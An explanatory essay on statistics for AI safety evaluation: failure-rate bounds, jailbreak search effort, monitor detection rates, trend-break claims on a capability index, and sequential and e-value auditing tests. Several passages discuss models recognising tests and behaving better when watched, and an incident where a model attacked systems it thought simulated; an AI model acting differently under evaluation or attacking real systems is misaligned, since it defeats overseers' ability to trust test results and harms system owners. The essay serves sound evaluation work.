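Comparing two models by whether testers found a failure rewards the one they tested less. The table shows the chance of a clean record.

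| True failure rate | 100 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 74% |

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100 runs. A model ten times as safe has only a 5% chance of showing none in 3,000 runs, and its testers will find three failures on average. A summary that listed only known failures would make the safer model look worse.

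Comparing upper limits on the failure rate corrects this. Zero failures in 100 runs gives an upper limit of 3%, while three failures in 3,000 runs gives one of about 0.26%, so the evidence of safety is much better for the model with the known failures.

Search effort includes more than the number of runs. It took about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for the newer model in AISI's comparison, so a tester who stopped after six would have reported that none was known. Reports of whether an attack succeeded should therefore also give the time spent, the attackers' skill and the tools they could use.

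A monitor searching old records can also miss failures. If it catches a share d of real failures, finding none in n runs gives an upper limit of about 3/(n × d) on the failure rate, so catching only half of them doubles the limit. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but that result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

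### Models that recognise tests

Even when the test, number of runs and measure stay the same, a failure rate may fall because the newer model is better at recognising that it is being tested and behaves better for that reason. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. According to 杨, Anthropic has not fully established why its models improved on Siren, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

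A small formula shows how much recognition could explain:

observed failure rate = a × s + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of tests that the model recognises, s is its failure rate on those tests, and r is its failure rate on the rest. Usually r is the better guide to real use. In the extreme case, the model never fails a test it recognises, so s is zero and r is the observed rate divided by 1 − a. For the 3.1% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2, this gives the following:

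| Share of tests recognised | 0% | 43% | 80% | 92% | 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate when the model does not recognise the test | 3.1% | 5.4% | 16% | 39% | 78% |

At 92%, the hidden failure rate would equal the 39% of Mythos 5, and recognition alone could account for the whole improvement.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If 43% also held in the sandbox test, test recognition could explain only a small part of the fall from 39%. It could still reverse the close comparison with Opus 5.5, because the hidden rate would be 5.2% for Opus 5.5 and 5.4% for Mythos 5.2.

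AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a far higher figure. In 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, recognition could in principle explain everything, but the two figures come from different tests and measure different things. A model that considers the possibility may behave exactly as it would have done anyway, while Anthropic's 43% counts only cases with a link to a choice. The 43% therefore seems the better basis for the calculation, although it depends on Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

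cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but offers little or no estimate of what this does to its behaviour. Comparing failure rates in recognised and unrecognised tests would not be enough. The most tempting scenarios may also be the most obviously artificial, and the comparison would then mix the effect of recognition with the effect of temptation. A better experiment would run the same scenarios in more and less realistic versions, or change the model's internal sense of being tested and leave everything else alone.

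Recognizing a test does not necessarily lower the failure rate, either. A model that thinks it is in an exercise may take risks because it believes nothing real is at stake. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the open internet. Believing it was in a test may have made Claude more willing to attack systems that turned out to be real.

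## How can an outsider test whether a window was selected?

An outsider with the published scores can work out how much the result changes in other time windows, and how often searching through many windows would produce an equally striking result if the trend were perfectly steady. The outsider can rarely see how the analyst chose the window.

Suppose someone had claimed in late April 2026 that AI progress had tripled in speed, citing two half-year windows. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose at 6.8 points a year from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, then at 21.1 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. The dates and scores are public, so readers can test the claim with a spreadsheet.

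### Running every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable version of an analysis and shows all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) applied it to a psychology study that had reported an effect of the menstrual cycle on religious belief, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to date each woman's cycle, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. found 120 reasonable combinations of these choices. Only seven gave a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce six on average.

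The method also shows which choices matter most. In a second study, an effect on social attitudes was nearly always significant if women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single, but not if they counted as in a relationship. A clearer question about relationship status would have done more to settle the result than any further analysis of the answers.

To test the ECI claim, a reader can first list the 13 record-setting reasoning models with their dates and scores. Any three of them can serve as start, breakpoint and end, which makes 286 combinations. Many of these compare windows only a few weeks long, so the reader might keep only the 57 in which both windows last at least 150 days. The reader can then calculate the slope ratio for each of the 57. Here, each slope is calculated from the first and last scores in its window.

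| Breakpoint | Combinations | Lowest ratio | Median | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 12 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

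The claimed ratio of 3.1 is the highest of the 57 combinations. The median is 1.2, and 13 show a slowdown. Only three give a ratio above 2, and all three place the breakpoint at GPT-5 Pro. If the pace had tripled in October and stayed there, breakpoints two months earlier or later should also show a clear acceleration, but most of them show little or none.

The choice of models matters as much as the dates. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro are more expensive versions of standard OpenAI models. Without OpenAI's Pro versions, GPT-5.5 held the record in April 2026, at 158.67, and the nearest breakpoints are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The slope ratio from o3 to GPT-5.5 is 1.3 with either breakpoint.

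A fair comparison must also use only data that was available when the claim was made. An analyst writing in April could not have used Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Only 37 of the 57 combinations were available to her, and hers is the highest of those too.

The 150-day minimum is itself a choice. A critic could make almost any result look fragile by adding many poor analyses, and a defender could make it look solid by omitting unwelcome ones. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, therefore proposes collecting the options from many people. Steegen et al. accept that deciding which options are reasonable takes judgment, but consider showing a single combination more misleading. A reader who writes down a reason for each option before calculating anything at least can't adjust the list to suit the answer.

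### How large a contrast does a search find by chance?

The table shows that the claim depends heavily on the window. To find out whether chance could explain it, we need the uncertainty of the difference between the two rates. If A, B and C are the scores of o3, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of the two windows in years,

difference = (C − B)/t₂ − (B − A)/t₁

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each score. Dividing its width by 3.29 gives standard errors of about 1.0, 1.1 and 1.8 points. GPT-5 Pro's score appears in both windows, so an error in it counts about twice as much as an error in either of the others. The difference of 14.3 points a year has a standard error of 5.8, so it is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.014. Ignoring the shared score would wrongly give a p-value of 0.004.

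A p-value of 0.014 would be fairly good evidence if the analyst had named these three models in advance. But any of the 11 models between the first and the last could have been the breakpoint. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of analyses tried. With 11 breakpoints it becomes 0.15. With all 57 combinations it becomes 0.79, and with 286 it exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

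This correction is conservative because it allows for the worst case, in which no two analyses ever give a false positive together, whereas analyses that share data often do. For the analyst who tests accumulating data five times at the 5% level, Bonferroni gives an upper limit of 25% on the false positive rate, but the true rate is 14%. Most of the 57 combinations also share models, so a p-value that accounted for this overlap would probably be well below 0.79.

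However, it can't be below 0.05. Twelve of the 13 models can be divided into four non-overlapping sets of three, all of which are among the 57.

- o1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Pro
- o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex
- o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro
- o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5

If the errors in the scores are independent, so are these four comparisons. The chance that at least one of them reaches 2.5 standard errors is 1 − (1 − 0.014)⁴, or about 5.4%, and the other 53 comparisons can only raise it. The claim therefore misses the usual 5% threshold after correction for the search.

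Both calculations treat the errors as independent, but they probably aren't, because the index estimates every model's score from overlapping benchmarks. If a benchmark is harder than estimated, the scores of several neighbouring models will all be too low. Epoch AI refitted the index 500 times on resampled data to get its intervals. Anyone with those refits could account for the shared errors by calculating the difference between the two rates in each one.

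### Repeating the search on series without a break

An outsider can replace these limits with a single figure by simulating many series in which the trend never changes and searching each one as the analyst could have searched the real one. The figure is the share of simulated series whose best result is at least as large as the reported one.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, tested for a break at nearly every one of 158 quarters, when economists were debating whether American growth had changed course after the war. By the textbook standard, a test statistic above 3.1 was significant at the 5% level, and five dates passed. He then generated 1,000 artificial series with no break. Even for a date fixed in advance in the middle of the series, the textbook test found a break about 20% of the time, because its threshold was too low for a series of this kind and should have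 been 5.5.

The significance threshold rose to 10.2 for an analyst who picks the date with the largest effect. The largest value in the real data was 6.14, which about 40% of the artificial series exceeded, so the five breaks that had looked significant were not evidence of any break.

Christiano also found that the correction depends heavily on how the analyst chose the date. Someone who looks only at the early 1970s, because of the oil shock, has searched much less than someone who searched the whole period. Likewise, an analyst of AI trends who tests only the autumn of 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, needs a smaller correction than one who tried every release, but readers usually have to trust her account of which dates she tested.

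Economists now have standard tests for a break at an unknown date. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains that the ordinary thresholds fail because, if the trend never changed, there is no true break date and the usual theory does not apply. Andrews's test takes the largest statistic over all candidate dates and compares it with a higher threshold. For a change in one parameter, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives a 1% threshold of 12.16, compared with 6.63 for a known date, so the estimated change must be at least 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.6.

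These published thresholds assume a long series, and Hansen warns that in small samples the test finds far too many breaks. In his own example, about 50 years of quarterly American GDP, the published thresholds give a p-value of 0.008, but simulation gives 0.106. Thirteen AI models are a much smaller sample than 200 quarters. The theory also assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the period. A time trend breaks this assumption because its explanatory variable, the calendar date, keeps increasing. Simulation is therefore the better choice for a series of AI scores.

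For the ECI claim it would work like this.

1. Fit one straight line to the 13 scores. It rises by 14 points a year.
2. Keep the real release dates. At each date, take the value on the line and add a random error of the usual size, about 1.2 points.
3. Calculate all 57 comparisons and record the largest, measured in standard errors. The slope ratio itself is a poor measure here, because it becomes enormous whenever the earlier rate happens to be close to zero.
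4. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of artificial series in which the largest comparison reaches 2.5 standard errors is the corrected p-value.

A more faithful version would simulate every release and keep only those that set a record. Otherwise the simulated series would lack the lucky scores that a frontier series tends to include.

### Judging many analyses together

A simulation can also test the whole set of results instead of the most extreme one. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a method that sorts the estimates from all reasonable analyses by size, plots them as a curve, and marks the choices behind each one. The method then tests whether chance could have produced the curve as a whole.

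Their working paper, *Specification Curve* (2015), applies this to a well-known claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. The journal that published the claim later printed four critiques, each with its own preferred analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 reasonable analyses, of which 37 gave a significant effect. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removes any real connection between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 analyses each time. In 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, at least 37 analyses were significant.

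Of the 1,728 analyses of the real data, 1,704 associated female names with more deaths, but the p-value for that level of agreement is 0.16. Analyses of the same data tend to agree even when there is no real effect. The same caution applies to the agreement across Epoch AI's four rules for choosing models.

Real effects can pass this test easily. In a field experiment on job applications, employers were significantly less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names in 85 of 90 analyses. None of the 500 shuffled data sets produced nearly that many significant results.

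To test for a break in a trend, the artificial data have to keep the steady rise and leave out only the break, as in the four steps above. Shuffling the scores across dates would remove the rise as well. The test would then be against no progress, and every AI series would show an effect.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) applied the same reasoning to forecasts. Its test compares the best method's advantage over a simple benchmark with the advantage that the best of the same number of useless methods would have had by luck. The test resamples the data in blocks of neighbouring observations, so the artificial histories keep some of the links between one period and the next. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) used the test on rules for trading shares.

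This test would be a natural next step for Epoch AI's comparison of eight growth curves. It would use the straight line as the benchmark and check whether the best of the other seven curves beat it by more than would be expected by chance when picking the best of seven.

### Which checks can show the most?

Leaving out one model at a time is the easiest check but the least informative. For the ECI claim, we can replace each of the three models with the record-setting model just before or after it.

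| Model left out | Ratio with the previous record-setter | Ratio with the next one |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The result depends most on GPT-5 Pro, so more benchmark scores for that model would be the most useful new evidence. But a true result can also depend on one or two points, especially soon after a change. Leaving out one model at a time also misses errors that several models share, because the error remains in the others.

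A walk-forward analysis, like the one Anthropic ran on its own index, can show how often a method raises a false alarm. One simple rule produces exactly the claimed window. It splits the 12 months up to the latest record in half and uses the record-setting models nearest to the start, midpoint and end. Below is what that rule would have given at each new record, starting with the first that had a full year of data behind it.

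| Latest record | Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Feb 2026 | Mar 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The ratio was 1.0 in March, 3.1 in April and 1.0 again in June. The rule is reasonable and doesn't search over windows, but its results are so unstable that a single reading means little. An analyst who applied it after every record and published only in April would be selecting when to publish, which would affect readers in much the same way as selecting the window.

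This version uses the scores as they stood in September 2026. A strict walk-forward analysis would use the scores that the index gave at each date, as Anthropic's analysis did. Because the data are old, whoever designs the rule today also knows how the series turned out and can pick a rule that would have performed well.

Data released after the claim don't have this weakness. If the record had kept rising by 21.1 points a year after April 2026, a new record on 9 June would have been about 164.4. Epoch AI's steady line gives 162.0 for that date. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is closer to the steady line, but its 90% interval of 159 to 166 includes both values.

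By 9 November the two predictions had moved further apart, to 173 and 168. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which favours the faster rate, but part of that score may come from the new version of the index. If the new version added 3 points, as it may have done for GPT-6 Astra, the comparable score would be 171, about halfway between the predictions.

So the claim that looked weakest in the multiverse has held up fairly well since. This doesn't establish that progress tripled in October 2025, because that statement also depends on the slow half-year before. But the faster rate may have been closer to the truth than anyone could have shown in April. A claim that fails the check has poor evidence behind it, but it can still be right.

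Epoch AI has published its trend line, with prediction intervals, up to 1 January 2027, which makes the next such test possible. The line predicts a score of 170 for a record-setting model released on that day, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. A score outside that range would count against the steady trend, although one model in ten should fall outside it even if the trend holds. For the test to be fair, the new score has to be on the same version of the index, and the reader has to accept whichever model sets the next record.

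### What these checks can miss

A test on a short series has little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real change. Suppose 13 models come out at equal intervals over 21 months, each about 1.2 points from the trend, as in the ECI series. The pace starts at 14 points a year and rises halfway through. The table shows roughly how often a test at the 5% level would detect the increase. The lower row uses the correction for 11 possible breakpoints.

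| True increase in pace | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst names the right date in advance | 28% | 79% | over 99% |
| Analyst searches for the date | 7% | 47% | over 99% |

A doubling of the pace in the middle of the series is easy to detect, but a test that has to search for the date of the change would miss a 25% increase more than nine times out of ten. Recent changes are harder to detect. If the pace doubled at the third-last model, about three and a half months before the end of the series, the same test would detect it only about 28% of the time. Hansen makes the same point about economic forecasting, where the standard test is weakest at the end of the series, the part that matters most. Finding no significant break is therefore weak evidence against a claim that progress has just sped up.

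Unpublished results are a harder problem. White describes an old fraud in which a newsletter tells half its readers that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week it drops the readers who got the wrong prediction. If it starts with 10,240 readers, ten of them will have seen ten correct predictions in a row after ten weeks. Those ten readers can't detect the fraud from the letters they received. White's own check has the same limit, because it can correct for other people's searches only if their results are included. An outsider who rebuilds a published AI series can try every window in it, but can't recover the results of a benchmark that the company ran and left out.

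An outsider can still estimate how much hidden searching would be needed to explain a result. With a p-value of 0.014, 50 independent attempts would have an even chance of producing a result at least as extreme. With a p-value of one in a million, it would take almost 700,000 attempts, so hidden searching is a poor explanation.

Researchers sometimes look for evidence of selection with a p-curve, which plots the significant p-values from many studies. Real effects produce many very small p-values. If there are no real effects and researchers publish whatever falls below 0.05, the values will spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Some kinds of p-hacking make them bunch just under 0.05. But one claim supplies only one p-value, and even the simplest version of the test, which counts how many values fall below 0.025, needs at least five independent findings to get a result that chance would produce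 less than 5% of the time. Claims about AI trends often come without a p-value, and many reuse the same few data series.

Steegen et al. say that a multiverse analysis is not a formal test for selective reporting either. The claimed ECI window is the most extreme of 57, but one of them had to be the most extreme. Suppose one analyst in ten searches all 57 and publishes the most extreme, while the others pick one at random. Then 86% of the analysts who publish this window will have searched for it. If only one analyst in a hundred searches, the figure is 37%. We can't tell from the scores which search rate is closer to the truth.

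Honest analysts don't pick windows at random either. Splitting the past year in half is an obvious choice, and in late April 2026 it gave o3, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro as the models to compare, without any search over other windows.

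## How can evaluators look early and still control error?

An evaluator who is still collecting data can plan for early looks and use a test that allows them, whereas an outsider checking a published trend has to guess how often the analyst looked at the data. The evaluator may need to look early because testing is expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, which takes a million calls to run five times on a single model. She also shouldn't have to finish the schedule before reporting a serious fault she finds early.

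### Thresholds for five looks

Medical researchers faced this problem first, because it is wrong to keep giving patients a treatment that the data already show to be worse. They usually use a group sequential design, in which they plan a fixed number of looks at the data and make the threshold at each look strict enough to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Without the stricter thresholds, five looks would raise that chance to 14%.

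Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should have the same threshold. O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 that the threshold should start out almost impossible to cross and then relax. The p-values below follow from the University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring*. The last two rows apply them to the earlier example, in which an analyst compares a new model version with a known score of 50% and adds 100 questions at a time.

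| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions so far | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Pocock, p-value below | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, p-value below | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0084 | 0.0226 | 0.0414 |
| Pocock, points away from 50% | 12.1 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, points away from 50% | 22.8 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

At every look, the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds require the new version to have about 23 more or 23 fewer right answers than a 50% score would give. Under Pocock's rule, the required difference grows from 12 answers at the first look to 27 at the last.

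Pocock's rule catches large effects sooner than O'Brien and Fleming's but sets a stricter threshold at the final look. A p-value of 0.03 after all 500 questions is significant under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but not under Pocock's. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, works through designs with three looks and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Pocock's design may need up to 15% more data than a test with a single look, but if the effect is real, it needs 28% less on average. The corresponding figures for O'Brien and Fleming's design are 1.6% more and 20% less. Pocock now recommends against his own procedure, according to the University of Washington slides.

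### Spending the error as data arrive

Both rules assume equally spaced looks, which are hard to guarantee when access to a model may end early or a server may fail. In 1983, Lan and DeMets proposed fixing how fast the test uses up its 5% and calculating each threshold when the look takes place. If t is the share of the planned data collected so far, a popular choice is

error spent by t = 4 × (1 − Φ(2.2414 / √t))

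where Φ is again the probability of a value below a given point on the bell curve. The lecture slides apply this to a trial planned to run until 200 patients have died, with looks at the 58th and 110th deaths. The formula allows a total false positive rate of 0.006% by the first look, 0.5% by the second and 5% by the end. The p-value thresholds are then 0.00006, 0.005 and 0.048, so the two early looks cost almost nothing at the end.

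The timing of the looks must not depend on the results. An evaluator who sees a p-value just above the threshold and adds another look ten questions later loses the guarantee on the error rate.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used error spending. The trial stopped after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, because the p-value of 0.004 was below the threshold of 0.0125 for that look. The estimated benefit changed little after the researchers added the other patients already enrolled.

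### Betting against a hypothesis

E-values remove the need to plan the looks. The evaluator acts like a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if it were true. She starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it again on each new result. If the hypothesis is true, she can't expect to make a profit, so a large gain is evidence against it. Her capital after t results, W(t), is an e-value. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often it can grow large by luck:

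P(W(t) ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the hypothesis is true. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every run, stop whenever she likes, and reject the hypothesis if her capital has reached 20.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model's failure rate is at most 1%, and she suspects it is 3%. She multiplies her capital by the probability of each result at 3% divided by its probability at 1%. That is 0.03/0.01 = 3 for a failure and 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for a success. After three failures in 100 runs, she has

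3³ × (0.97/0.99)⁹⁷ ≈ 3.7

which is suggestive but far from 20. After six failures in 150 runs she has 3⁶ × (0.97/0.99)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 39 and can reject the hypothesis. The table shows how early the failures have to come.

| Number of failures | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest run at which they bring the capital to 20 | 17 | 72 | 127 | 182 | 401 |

To see why the bet is fair, let p be the true failure rate. The expected multiplier for one run is

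3p + (0.97/0.99)(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 this is 0.03 + 0.97 = 1. At any lower rate it is below 1, so the evaluator loses money on average. If 1,000 evaluators each start with one dollar and test a model that satisfies the hypothesis, their expected total is at most $1,000, no matter when each one stops. Anyone who stops on reaching $20 has at least $20, so on average at most 50 of them, or 5%, can reach it. For a model that fails exactly 1% of the time, the true figure is about 3.5%, because the last failure usually raises the capital above $20.

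The test adapts to how bad the model is.

| True failure rate | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average runs until rejection | 1,700 | 260 | 100 | 40 |

The test often misses failure rates just above 1%, because the capital tends to grow only if the rate is above about 1.8%. At 1.5%, the hypothesis is false, but the test has only about a 30% chance of ever rejecting it. The evaluator can cover more possibilities by dividing her capital among bets on several rates, or by adjusting each bet based on earlier results. Both methods are valid as long as she sets each bet before seeing its result.

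The same idea gives an interval for the failure rate. The evaluator tests every possible rate separately and keeps those not yet rejected. The rates kept at each look form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate. For an ordinary 95% interval, that guarantee applies only at one planned time.

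Looking early while still controlling error requires a wider interval. The table shows the width after 500 questions for a model that scores about 50%, using a common type of confidence sequence that works best near 500 questions.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| One planned look | ±4.4 points |
| O'Brien–Fleming, last of five looks | ±4.6 points |
| Pocock, last of five looks | ±5.4 points |
| Confidence sequence, unlimited looks | ±6.8 points |

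Narrowing the confidence sequence to ±4.4 would take about 1,250 questions. An evaluator who knows she will look five times should therefore use a group sequential design. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) extends the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming designs to continuous monitoring.

### Sequential tests of AI systems

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's design to stored results from 206 models that process both images and text. An evaluator who accepted an interval of ±2.5 points could stop after about 20% of the benchmark's roughly 14,400 questions. An interval of ±2 points required about 30% of the questions, and ±1.5 points required about half.

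Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise answer. An evaluator who knew the right number of questions in advance could save as much with a fixed test. Sequential testing helps because evaluators usually don't know that number, especially when they compare two models without knowing how far apart they are. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. The test usually stopped with at least 60% of the questions unused when the scores differed by more than 2 points, but it typically needed the whole benchmark when they differed by less than 1.2 points.

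A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs, and the sequential test separated 76%. The comparison favors the sequential test because it could use up to 14,400 questions. The study also didn't correct for comparing many pairs, so someone who ranks a whole leaderboard this way should expect more than 5% of these rankings to contain a false difference.

E-values suit a different task, which is watching a model that its developer keeps changing. In Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, the hypothesis is that the current version behaves like an approved earlier one. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network, φ, trained only on earlier prompts, then bets on how the scores will differ. If b and b′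 are the two scores, each prompt multiplies the capital by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

If the versions behave identically, the expected difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) is zero, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. The tolerance ε makes bets on small, acceptable changes lose money. If ε is zero, any lasting change in the scores counts, however small.

To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a translation test, 100 prompts were nearly always enough to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that translates much better.

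The tolerance is harder to set correctly. In two settings where the true change was supposed to be within the tolerance, the test raised false alarms in 3 of 24 trials. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more would occur about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate used to set the tolerance. The test also depends on the scoring program, and it can miss a change that appears only on rare prompts, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

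Testers who hunt for weaknesses choose each new case based on the last result, which breaks the assumptions of most statistical tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by testing a different hypothesis, that the system reaches a target accuracy on every group of inputs above a certain size. If that is true, no choice of group gives the tester a favourable bet, so she can choose freely without invalidating the test.

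They tried the method on a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. Its output matched human readers' 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the kind of fact. With a target of 83%, the automated tester learned to focus on the kinds of fact with low agreement and needed fewer notes than testers who followed a fixed plan. Across their experiments, some audits found a failure with as few as 20 observations.

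Other work from this year uses e-values where each judgement is expensive. *CELEUS* (2026) has human judges evaluate the most informative answers first and gives intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluation stops. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies systems that sample many answers to one question until a clear favourite emerges. A classical sequential test worked well in practice, although its error guarantee doesn't hold in that setting. The e-value version has a guarantee that does hold, and its measured error stayed below the limit with five models on four benchmarks.

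### Repeated scenarios, new prompts and late alarms

Early stopping exaggerates effects even when the thresholds are corrected. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with a true effect of 0.35 and ten looks at Pocock's threshold. Among the significant results, the average estimated effect was 0.53. An evaluator who stops early can report that a difference exists but needs more data to say how large it is. Arviv and colleagues add that early stopping makes results harder to reproduce, because a second evaluator may stop at a different point.

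Repeated runs of the same scenario can raise the false alarm rate even more. Suppose the evaluator runs each scenario five times in a row, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. If the model fails in 1% of scenarios, the hypothesis is true. But one failing scenario among the first 25 is enough to reject it, because the five failures multiply her capital by 3⁵ = 243. The false alarm rate is therefore at least 22%.

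The evaluator can fix this by betting once per scenario. If a share x of the scenario's runs fail, the multiplier becomes 0.98 + 2.02x, which still averages at most 1 under the hypothesis. Two failures in five runs give 1.79. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand price charts, likewise bets on independent episodes instead of the related questions within them. Five runs then yield only one bet, but it is more informative than a bet on a single run.

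Whether the evaluator can change the prompt during testing depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at most 1% with every prompt she might use, she can switch as often as she likes. If it concerns one particular prompt, or the average over ordinary users' requests, switching can make the bet unfair. A harder prompt that raises the failure rate from 1% to 2% also raises the expected multiplier from 1 to 1.02, and the capital will eventually reach 20. Rejecting the hypothesis then shows only that the model fails too often on some prompt she tried. She also can't reset her capital to 1 whenever she has lost most of it and ignore the earlier bets, because that is like rerunning a benchmark until it gives the score she wants.

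A long record without failures also delays the alarm when a model gets worse. After 300 runs without a failure, the capital in the worked test has shrunk to 0.002. If an update then raises the failure rate to 3%, the test needs about 720 further runs on average to reach 20, compared with 260 for a fresh start. To shorten the delay, the evaluator can keep half of her capital in reserve and start a second bet with it at run 300. The second bet has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold because it starts with half the capital, but the average delay still falls to about 310 runs. Zhou and colleagues use a more general version that spreads the capital over many possible starting points, so the tester doesn't have to guess when the change will come. Each extra starting point leaves less capital for the others.

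### False alarms and missed dangers

The 5% limit is a convention, and there is no reason to use the same limit for calling a model dangerous and for calling it safe. If an evaluator wrongly calls a safe model dangerous, the company loses time investigating, but people may be harmed if she wrongly calls a dangerous model safe. If the second mistake is 99 times as bad as the first, she minimises the expected loss by holding the model back whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1%.

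This is a reason to set a low bar for raising an alarm. If the evaluator in the worked test raises an alarm when her capital reaches 5, she accepts a false alarm rate of up to 20%. In return, she needs about 150 runs on average, instead of 260, to catch a model that fails 3% of the time.

Declaring the model safe requires a separate test, because failing to show that the failure rate is above 1% doesn't show that it is below 1%. This test's hypothesis is that the rate is at least 1%, and the evaluator bets that it is 0.1%. Each success multiplies her capital by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10.

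| Highest acceptable chance of wrongly declaring the model safe | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed if none fails | 178 | 332 | 509 | 764 |

At the 5% level, the 3/n rule would need about 300 runs with no failures, so being able to stop at any time takes about 10% more runs. A single failure adds about 255 runs. Until one of the two tests reaches its threshold, the result is "undecided", and the developer needs a rule for what to do with the model in the meantime.

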